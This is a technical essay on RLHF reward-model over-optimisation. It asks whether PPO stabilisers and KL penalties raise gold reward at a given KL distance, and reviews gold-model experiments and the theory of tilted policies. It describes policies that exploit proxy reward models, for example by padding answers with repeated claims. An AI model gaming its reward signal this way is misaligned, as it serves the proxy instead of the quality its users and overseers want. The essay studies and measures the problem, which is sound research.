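# Do PPO stabilisers raise true reward at a given KL distance, or only reach over-optimisation sooner?

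## The question and the measurement that would answer it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The initial policy is the one that enters the third step.

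### The training loop

The usual optimiser for the third step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), works in rounds. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model gives each finished response a single number. Another network, the value network, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, roughly, the reward that followed it minus that prediction, so a positive advantage means the response turned out better from that point on than the value network predicted. PPO takes several gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. It then discards these responses and samples new ones from the updated policy.

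Most implementations also charge the policy for moving away from where it began. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the price of distance. The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained policy to the initial one, or KL distance for short. Its unit is the nat. At a KL distance of 3 nats a typical response of the trained policy is about twenty times ($e^3$) as probable under that policy as under the initial one. In practice, as Lambert explains, programs estimate the quantity by sampling a response from the current policy, computing its log-probability under both models and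 subtracting.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists distribution shift, reward hacking and unstable optimisation as central concerns of this loop. Practitioners address the instability with stabilisers, which are implementation choices in PPO that keep training from diverging and are not meant to change the stated objective. Advantage whitening rescales each batch of advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value clipping limits how far the value network's predictions may move in one update, and ratio clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor. Adaptive KL control adjusts $\lambda$ during training to hold the KL distance near a target. It is a borderline case because $\lambda$ is part of the objective.

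Reward hacking and instability are different problems, so fixing instability may not reduce reward hacking. A stabiliser might produce better responses at a given KL distance from the initial policy. It might instead produce the same sequence of policies in fewer steps, including the late ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that people care about. In many runs, quality first rises with the proxy reward, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. That later stage is over-optimisation. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores are a poor measure of quality.

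*Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through training with GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value network. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 (42 correct) to 0.333 (28 correct). This is one run with a small test set, but the questions have known answers, so they allow a direct check of performance. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, and collecting human ratings at every checkpoint would cost too much.

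In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter "gold" model, in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then trained policies to maximise the proxy's score alone, and scored the resulting policies with both the proxy and the gold model, whose score is the gold reward. They shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, which makes the curves of different reward models start from the same point.

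The design is still in use. *APLOT* (2025) describes tests with a 27-billion-parameter gold model on 300 prompts, in which the gold reward of several proxy models levelled off or declined once KL distance passed 2 nats. Those tests optimised with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Lambert recounts that Anthropic tried a variant with human labels. It split the preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised against one and scored with both. Because the two models share a labelling procedure and an architecture, they probably share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake will score well on both. Gao and colleagues concede that their own method has a related limit, since a gold model captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what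 people actually want.

### Three things called "the frontier"

RLHF papers often plot reward against KL distance and use the term "frontier" when describing the plot. The term has at least three meanings, and a stabiliser can affect what it refers to in only two of them.

In its strictest sense the frontier is the highest reward that any policy whatever could have at a given KL distance. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work this limit out exactly. The policy that maximises the penalised objective above is the tilted policy,

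$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

the initial policy reweighted in favour of high-reward responses, with $Z_\lambda$ making the probabilities sum to one. No policy at the same KL distance can earn more, since it would then beat the maximiser at its own objective. Taking logarithms gives $\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{init}}) = r/\lambda - \log Z_\lambda$. Average this once over responses from $\pi_\lambda$ and once over responses from $\pi_{\text{init}}$, subtract, and the unknown $Z_\lambda$ drops out:

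$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}[r] = \lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\right].$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the whole limit without training, using 10,000 samples per prompt from the initial policy. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the limit. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every distance tested, even though the plotted runs were the best of an extensive sweep.

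Training in that experiment maximised the same reward that was measured, so the shortfall shows weak optimisation and is not evidence about over-optimisation. It does show that a change to PPO could raise proxy reward at a given KL distance, though gold reward might not rise with it. Replacing $r$ with gold reward in the same formula gives the highest gold reward possible at each distance. No stabiliser can change that limit, because it depends on neither PPO nor the proxy.

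"Frontier" can also mean the curve that a single run traces during training, with one point per checkpoint. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots such curves, with the trained reward on the vertical axis. Ordinary PPO overshot in KL distance and then came back, so its curve is hook-shaped. Such a run can have two different rewards at the same KL distance, and a rule that stops training at a set distance may stop it the first time it gets there, before it returns with a higher reward.

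The third meaning is the upper envelope of the points from many runs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, a method for training a policy directly on preference pairs, draws one from 22 runs on a sentiment task. The PPO runs had target KL distances of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and every policy was scored with the true reward function every 100 steps. Such an envelope may lie far below the strict limit, partly because PPO optimises imperfectly and partly because most runs train on only a proxy. Even the exact tilted policy for a flawed proxy will usually earn less gold reward than the strict limit.

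A frontier shift means that gold reward is higher or lower at the same KL distance, either on the gold–KL curve of one run or on the envelope of many runs trained on the proxy.

### Four effects a stabiliser could have

The least interesting possibility is that a stabiliser only moves PPO along the same curve of gold reward against KL distance in fewer steps. In the invented figures below, the run with the stabiliser reaches the same policies in half the steps.

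| Step | KL, plain | Proxy, plain | Gold, plain | KL, trick | Proxy, trick | Gold, trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 36 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| 600 | 36 | 2.4 | 0.70 | – | – | – |

Both runs have the same gold reward at the same KL distance: 0.60 at 4 nats, 0.90 at 16 and 0.70 at 36. Comparing them at the same step gives a different result depending on when training stops. The trick appears to double gold reward at step 100 and raise it by half at step 200, but it appears harmful at step 300. Plotted against steps, the curve with the trick peaks and falls earlier, while plotted against KL the two curves coincide. The trick saves computing time, which is useful, but plain PPO would reach the same policies with more steps.

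Only a plot of true reward against KL can show whether a stabiliser raises reward at a given distance, which would appear as a vertical gap between the curves. If PPO with the stabiliser reached 1.00 at 16 nats where plain PPO reaches 0.90, that would be a frontier shift. On a plot against training steps, the same shift could appear as a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on how fast KL grows in each run. A stabiliser that slowed training but raised true reward at a given KL would look bad in most ablation tables.

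A stabiliser can also leave the curve of gold reward against KL unchanged and only change where on it the run ends. Suppose a stabiliser holds the policy at 16 nats, and at step 600 the gold reward is still 0.90, against 0.70 for plain PPO. Plotted against steps, the stabilised run's gold reward plateaus instead of declining, but plotted against KL, both runs follow the same curve and the stabilised run stops earlier along it. The plain run's checkpoint from step 400 would be an equally good policy. Gao and colleagues report this kind of effect for the KL penalty in their setting.

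Finally, a stabiliser may reduce the number of runs that fail. Suppose that without it, three of five random seeds reach a gold reward of 0.90 and two collapse to −1.00, giving a mean of 0.14. If the stabiliser prevents both collapses, the mean rises to 0.90 even though no successful run has improved. Plotted against training steps, the average curve rises and the spread narrows. Plotted against KL, the successful runs overlap, and the failed runs appear as stray points far below them, or are absent if the experimenters dropped them. Experimenters should therefore report the share of failed runs separately, alongside the curve for the successful ones.

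### Matched-KL comparisons and their traps

To tell a frontier shift from the other effects, we have to compare the procedures at checkpoints with equal KL distance. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for this comparison, although its subject is not PPO. It treats KL distance as a budget and plots many checkpoints from two kinds of training, one that learns from the policy's own fresh samples and one that learns from a fixed dataset. A golden preference model judged each checkpoint against a fixed opponent. On four datasets, training on fresh samples generally won more often at equal KL distance and also reached a higher peak. The comparison pooled a sweep of settings for the fixed-dataset method but used a single untuned setting for the other, which strengthens the result because the fixed-dataset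 method had more chances to do well.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning use KL so differently. The warning applies less to two PPO runs that differ in one setting. Even where KL distance is a poor measure of optimisation, a policy's gold reward at 10 nats is still well defined.

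The most common mistake is to compare final checkpoints. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers three training objectives from the DPO family, seven penalty strengths and three model sizes. Runs with a weak penalty performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL distance grew. A comparison at the end of training would measure such a run well past its peak, and might compare it with a slower run that has just reached its own.

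Choosing each method's best checkpoint by its gold reward introduces a new error. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, ends its reward–KL curves at the highest gold reward that each method reached. People who train on a real proxy have no gold scores to choose by. The maximum of several noisy measurements is also too high on average. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.08 on average. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints and settings tried, so it favours the method with the larger sweep and affects envelopes more than single curves. A fair procedure would choose checkpoints using only proxy reward and KL distance, or choose them on one set of prompts and score them on another.

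Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so fifty of them do not count as fifty experiments. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a rival algorithm over a range of penalty coefficients and attributes most of the differences between their reward–KL curves to noise. If two distinct algorithms are that hard to separate, testing a single stabiliser will require several seeds per arm. Each arm will also need tuning. In the PPO sweep of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, two runs differ, among the listed settings, only in learning rate. Their largest reward gains were 0.918 at the higher rate and 1.908 at the lower. If the baseline's learning rate is too high, a similar gap could be wrongly attributed to a stabiliser that happens to shrink the updates.

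The horizontal axis has errors too. The standard estimate of KL distance averages the log-probability ratio over sampled responses. It is correct on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, stress that its variance is high and that it can even come out negative, which the true quantity never does. A popular correction keeps the estimate from going negative, yet its variance can be unbounded. Their own estimator replaces the log-ratio of the one sampled token, at each position, with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Its variance is never larger than that of the standard estimate. In the invented table gold reward climbs by 0.04 per nat between 4 and 9 nats, so an error of 2 nats there would pass for a gold difference of 0.08. (Amini and colleagues also used the improved estimator's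 gradient in training, and the resulting models appeared more often on the reward–KL frontier. A team that changes its estimator inside the training loop has changed the run as well as the ruler.)

Even a precise KL figure may measure the wrong distance. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) claims a better reward–KL frontier for DAR, a method that holds the policy near a mixture of the initial and current policies. The KL plotted for DAR is a corresponding blend of the distances to those two policies. Because it includes the distance to a recent policy, it will usually be smaller than the distance to the initial policy, and that difference alone would move DAR's points to the left. Confusing per-token KL with whole-response KL creates a similar problem, since whole-response KL sums over tokens and tends to grow with length.

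The hardest confound to remove is KL distance that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose that the initial policy opens 5 per cent of its responses with a certain stock phrase, and that training drifts until every response opens with it and is otherwise unchanged. The drift adds $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, of KL distance. If the phrase affects neither reward model's score, a stabiliser that prevented the drift would move the whole gold–KL curve 3 nats to the left. By the definition above this counts as a frontier shift, since the policy reaches the same gold reward at a smaller distance, but the policy would exploit the proxy's mistakes exactly as much as before. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward helps to tell the cases apart. If two runs differ on the gold–KL plot and coincide on the gold–proxy plot, the stabiliser has avoided KL distance that didn't affect reward. If the run with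 the stabiliser also has more gold reward at equal proxy reward, the policy has found responses that the proxy overrates less.

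## What gold-reward experiments found about KL penalties and early stopping

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of this question. They measured how gold reward changes with KL distance under PPO, then checked whether a KL penalty alters the relationship. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and the prompts behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Most runs used mostly default PPO settings to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the largest proxy had 3 billion. The KL penalty was zero outside one sweep.

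### A formula for the gold–KL curve

Gold reward rose with KL distance at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that a curve with two fitted constants matched the PPO runs well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The slope of this curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting it to zero gives the position of the peak, and putting that position back into the formula gives the height:

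$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Gold reward returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times $d^*$. The KL distance there, in nats, is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.39$, so gold reward peaks at a KL distance of about 55 nats, where it reaches $0.2 \times 7.39 \approx 1.48$. The table compares this curve with one whose $\beta$ is 10% smaller.

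| KL distance (nats) | 25 | 55 | 100 | 225 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, β = 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Gold reward, β = 0.18 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 1.21 |

The small change in $\beta$ moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises it by a quarter. A stabiliser that shifted the frontier would likewise change $\alpha$ or $\beta$. One that only sped up training would change how fast $d$ grows but leave both constants the same. Without a penalty, KL distance in these experiments grew roughly quadratically with the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly.

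A single value of $\alpha$ fitted the PPO runs for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy covered less KL distance per step than a 1.2-billion one, and it gained less gold reward because it started from a higher level. But the two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A plot against training steps would therefore have made the larger policy look more resistant to over-optimisation than it was.

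Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Part of any proxy score is noise, so a policy that raises its score gains some noise along with real quality. If noise and quality are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal, and most of $\beta$, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. PPO settings don't change the noise in the proxy, but they could conceivably change which unfamiliar responses the policy moves towards.

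The formula has less support for PPO than for best-of-N sampling. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, to data up to about 6 nats and then confirmed its prediction at about 10. They chose the PPO version by trying several forms on the data. One alternative, with $\log(1+d)$ in place of $\log d$, was more realistic near zero but extrapolated much worse. The form they kept has an infinite slope at the origin, which cannot be right, so it is unreliable for the first few nats of training.

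### The KL-penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training with a range of penalty coefficients, keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. Under the larger coefficients, KL distance stopped growing during the run, and gold reward levelled off with it. The curves of gold reward against KL distance lay on top of one another for the different coefficients. They concluded that the penalty acts on gold reward like early stopping.

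At a given KL distance, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. Because this widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other PPO experiments.

Invented numbers make the combination easier to see. Suppose that at 30 nats a plain run has a proxy reward of 3.3 and a gold reward of 1.4, while a penalised run has 3.7 and 1.4. Someone who wants gold reward could skip the penalty, stop the plain run at 30 nats and lose nothing. Someone who wants proxy reward could not, because the plain run never reaches 3.7 at that distance. The two policies must also be different, since the same proxy gives them different average scores. So the penalty does not simply halt PPO at a point that it would have passed anyway. It leads to a different policy that happens to be equally good by the gold model's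 standard. (The next section takes up the conditions under which stopping early and penalising do produce the same policy.)

The shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured meant that a change to PPO could still raise proxy reward at a given KL distance. The KL penalty did raise it in Gao and colleagues' sweep, but none of the gain carried over to gold reward. A team that judged the penalty by its proxy–KL curve would have counted it as an improvement.

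A penalised run stops moving away from the initial policy once another nat of KL distance adds less to the proxy reward than the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ subtracts. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If it equals $0.6d$, a rough estimate is that the run stops at $d = 0.3/\lambda$, which is a KL distance of $0.09/\lambda^2$ nats. It therefore stops at 100 nats with a coefficient of 0.03 and at 25 nats with a coefficient of 0.06. On the first curve in the table, both runs end with a gold reward of 1.39, the first past the peak and the second short of it. Real runs will differ from this estimate, partly because the penalty itself raises the proxy curve. But if the stopping distance does vary with the inverse square of the coefficient, a modest error in setting $\lambda$ can leave the run far from the peak.

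### How firm the overlap is

Gao and colleagues judged by eye that the gold curves overlapped. In the Alignment Forum thread where leogao announced the paper, a reader asked whether they had quantified the equivalence with early stopping. A reply on the authors' behalf said they had only observed the overlap, and were less confident in this result than in others in the paper. The reader also asked for the KL distance between an early-stopped policy and a penalised one, but the respondent did not have that figure.

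Judging by eye is risky here because the top of a gold–KL curve is flat. Suppose a penalty let PPO reach the same policies as before with 20 per cent less KL distance. At 50 nats, the penalised run would have the policy that the plain run reaches at 62.5. On the first curve in the table, gold reward is 1.476 at 50 nats and 1.474 at 62.5, a difference too small to see on a plot. Proxy reward, if it grows in proportion to $d$, would be 12 per cent higher. Near the peak, then, reaching the same policies at a smaller KL distance would look just like what Gao and colleagues reported, which was more proxy reward and no change in gold reward.

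The two explanations predict different gold rewards further from the peak. With the same 20 per cent saving, the penalised run would have a higher gold reward than the unpenalised run at 5 nats (1.04 against 0.98) and a lower one at 225 nats (0.61 against 0.88). Curves that overlap on both sides of the peak would therefore rule out the saving. The far side is hard to check, however, because a strong penalty stops the run before it gets there. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, as in the earlier example of the stock phrase, would show which explanation is right.

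Another reader in leogao's thread had noticed the mismatch between the proxy and gold curves and asked what caused it. The reply was that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach a given KL distance, and perhaps those extra steps "do something weird", but this was only a guess.

If the guess is right, each extra step gives the policy another chance to pick up the proxy's mistakes, and anything else that makes PPO take more steps per nat might also widen the gap. A plain run with a lower learning rate would be a simple test, since it also needs more steps to cover the same distance. Gao and colleagues' remarks don't fit the guess well, because PPO's built-in restraint on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL distance, yet it appeared to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

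The reader who raised the mismatch also expected the overlap to fail for very good proxies. Such a proxy would score outputs almost exactly as the gold model does, so a penalty that raises proxy reward at a given KL distance would have to raise gold reward too. The reply described another possibility, that the penalty's advantage on the proxy comes entirely from exploiting the proxy's errors and disappears when few errors are left. The sweep used only one proxy size, so its results can't show which is correct.

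Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the PPO settings that the experimenter chooses before training. When asked for details in the thread, the respondent mentioned some evidence that other settings did not lead to the same behaviour, and said that the behaviour had recurred in other environments. The paper includes neither set of runs.

The sweep varied only the penalty coefficient, so it offers no direct evidence about advantage whitening or value clipping. The overlap shows that one change to PPO can slow a run down without altering its gold–KL curve. The same may not be true of every other change, especially since the sensitivity to hyperparameters suggests that some settings matter.

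### Gold-model experiments since 2022

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences. They also ran a version with a quarter of the preference labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. PPO over-optimised in this setting too. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one over-optimised policy named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub for the rest of a long paragraph.

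Their main proposal was to replace the single proxy with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. One variant gives each response the lowest of the five scores. Another takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so a response loses reward when the five scores differ. Both make it harder for the policy to gain reward from an error in only one proxy.

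With a single proxy and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which greatly reduced the final policy's gold reward. We would expect this if the penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent gold reward from falling can easily halt the policy well before the peak. In the rough calculation above, raising the coefficient twentyfold cuts the resting distance by a factor of 400.

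Either of the two cautious ensembles alone reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate the rest, with no noticeable loss of gold reward. The penalty could have done this without shifting the frontier. If the ensemble makes gold reward fall more slowly after its peak, a light penalty can hold the run anywhere in a wide range of KL distances and still leave it close to the peak. Even for the single proxy, the coefficient that Coste and colleagues selected for the best final gold reward was 0.01, not 0.2, which suggests that the stronger penalty lost more gold reward before the peak than it preserved afterwards.

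These conclusions about the penalty are based on final scores after 3,000 steps and on whether gold reward had declined by then, rather than on gold reward at equal KL distance. They therefore neither confirm nor contradict the overlap. Fixed step counts also caused problems elsewhere in the study. Policies trained on the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies improved more slowly, so Coste and colleagues doubled the number of steps for them. The ensembles' advantage was clearer in the longer runs.

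Their KL distances are also not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because they averaged half the square of the log-probability ratio, while the standard estimate averages the log-ratio itself. The two estimates agree closely when the policies are close together, but not when they are far apart. If the formula is applied to whole responses, a response with a log-ratio of 20 counts as 20 in the standard average and 200 in theirs. Two policies at the same true distance can also get different values from their estimate if the log-ratio varies more between responses in one than in the other.

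Coste and colleagues also found that proxies differing only in their random seed can behave very differently under optimisation. In their best-of-N tests, the proxy with the worst validation loss showed no over-optimisation, while others with better losses did. Researchers who test a stabiliser against a single proxy could therefore mistake a quirk of that proxy for an effect of the stabiliser.

In the most recent of these studies, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) kept the KL penalty constant and varied the proxy over several rounds of training. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the proxy and optimised the policy again. The policy had 410 million parameters, most proxies had 70 million, and the gold model was the one Coste and colleagues had used. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 6,000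 PPO steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the one that had worked for the ensembles. They grouped checkpoints from their eight seeds by KL distance and averaged gold reward within each group, so this is a matched-KL comparison.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level, so a penalty this small gave little protection. In later rounds, gold reward stayed positive at the same distances. When the proxy was trained on the pooled preferences of all rounds, gold reward at a given KL distance rose with each round. This frontier shift occurred with the PPO settings and the penalty unchanged.

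Gao and colleagues had predicted a gain of this kind from their formula. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, that the distances add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which exceeds the result of a single round by $\beta d\log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Wolf and colleagues did see the improvements shrink, with most methods gaining little after the third round.

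The agreement is less close than it looks, because the formula describes a policy that continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained that way, policies that had over-optimised early rarely recovered, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable method reset the policy to its starting point each round and kept only the accumulated preferences. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method they tried.

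## Why the path of optimisation can matter at equal KL distance

Two policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy can give quite different answers. This happened with the penalised and unpenalised runs in Gao and colleagues' sweep, although their gold rewards matched. Whether gold rewards must match depends on the path the optimiser takes. For one idealised optimiser, changing its speed or adding a KL penalty doesn't change the path, so gold rewards at a given KL distance must match. Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path, and a small example shows that gold reward can then differ widely.

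### The tilted policy as the only optimum

Take a single prompt and write $\pi_0$ for the initial policy. Solving the definition of the tilted policy, $\pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\lambda}/Z_\lambda$, for the reward gives $r(y) = \lambda\log(\pi_\lambda(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \lambda\log Z_\lambda$. If we substitute this into the penalised objective, we get, for any policy $\pi$ whatever,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

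The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so the tilted policy is the unique maximiser.

If a policy $\pi$ has the same KL distance as the tilted policy $\pi_\lambda$ but earns $\varepsilon$ less reward, applying the identity to both and subtracting gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) = \varepsilon/\lambda$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding inequality for policies at or below the same KL distance. A method that nearly matches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL must therefore produce a policy close to $\pi_\lambda$.

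This limits how much gold reward can vary. If the gold scores of all responses lie within a range of width $G$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average gold rewards of $\pi$ and $\pi_\lambda$ differ by at most $G\sqrt{\varepsilon/2\lambda}$. Two training procedures that both come close to the best proxy reward at a given distance can therefore differ only slightly in gold reward, and they can differ more the further they fall short of it.

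### When training only changes speed

Mirror ascent is an optimiser that moves in steps and charges each step for its distance from the current policy. From $\pi_k$ it moves to the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The objective contains no penalty for distance from the initial policy. But each step is a penalised problem of the kind just solved, with $\pi_k$ in place of $\pi_0$ and $1/\eta$ in place of $\lambda$, so

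$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}, \qquad\text{and after } k \text{ steps}\qquad \pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\eta r(y)}.$$

This is the tilted policy with $\lambda = 1/t$, where $t = k\eta$ is the total training time. For example, stopping unpenalised training at time 1.5 gives the same policy as optimising with a penalty coefficient of 0.67. If the step size varies during training, the policy depends only on the sum of the step sizes.

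With very small steps, mirror ascent becomes natural-gradient ascent, which follows the direction that gains the most reward per unit of KL distance. (*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that the two agree to first order in the step size.) In this limit the log-probability of each response grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r].$$

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the step version with the advantage instead of the reward. The two versions are equivalent for a single choice, because the advantage subtracts the same average from every reward and normalising the probabilities cancels that subtraction.

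The result also holds for language models, which choose one token at a time. Suppose each token's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its exact advantage, which is the expected final reward after that token minus the expected final reward before it. When these advantages are added up over a response, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the reward of the whole response minus the average reward for the prompt. The log-probability of the response therefore grows at the same rate as in the equation above.

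A KL penalty does not change the path either. If natural-gradient ascent maximises the penalised objective, the policy at time $t$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{s(t)r(y)}$ with

$$s(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

The penalised run passes through the same policies more slowly and converges to $s = 1/\lambda$. With a coefficient of 0.5, it takes 2.77 units of time to reach the policy that the unpenalised run reaches in 1.5. Early stopping and the KL penalty are therefore two ways of choosing a point on the same path. When only the speed changes, gold reward at a given KL distance stays the same, however bad the proxy is.

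In the clean case, though, the proxy–KL curves of penalised and unpenalised runs would also overlap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, only the gold–KL curves overlapped, so PPO was not following this path.

Real training might leave the path partly because a neural network cannot adjust each prompt's responses separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses a model of training on tasks with checkable answers, in which all prompts share one set of solution strategies. The natural gradient still tilts the policy, but it reweights each strategy by its average reward over all prompts. In an invented example, strategy A solves only one type of prompt, which makes up 70 per cent of the total, and strategy B solves only the rest. The policy starts by using each strategy half the time. Once it uses A 69 per cent of the time, it has moved 0.074 nats and solves 58 per cent of prompts.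 A policy that could choose separately for each type of prompt would solve 69 per cent at the same distance.

### The path of ordinary gradient ascent

A softmax policy assigns every response a number $\theta_y$, called its logit, and sets $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_z e^{\theta_z}$. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. A small increase in $\theta_y$ raises $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other $\pi(z)$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(z)$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

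$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\right).$$

The natural gradient moves each logit at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, without the factor $\pi(y)$ that ordinary gradient ascent includes. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison and shows that the extra factor makes ordinary gradient ascent slow to raise the probability of rare responses. A response with a probability of 1 in 100 appears in about 1 sample in 100, so an algorithm that follows the natural gradient from samples has to give that response a hundred times the weight when it appears. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction makes the updates noisier.

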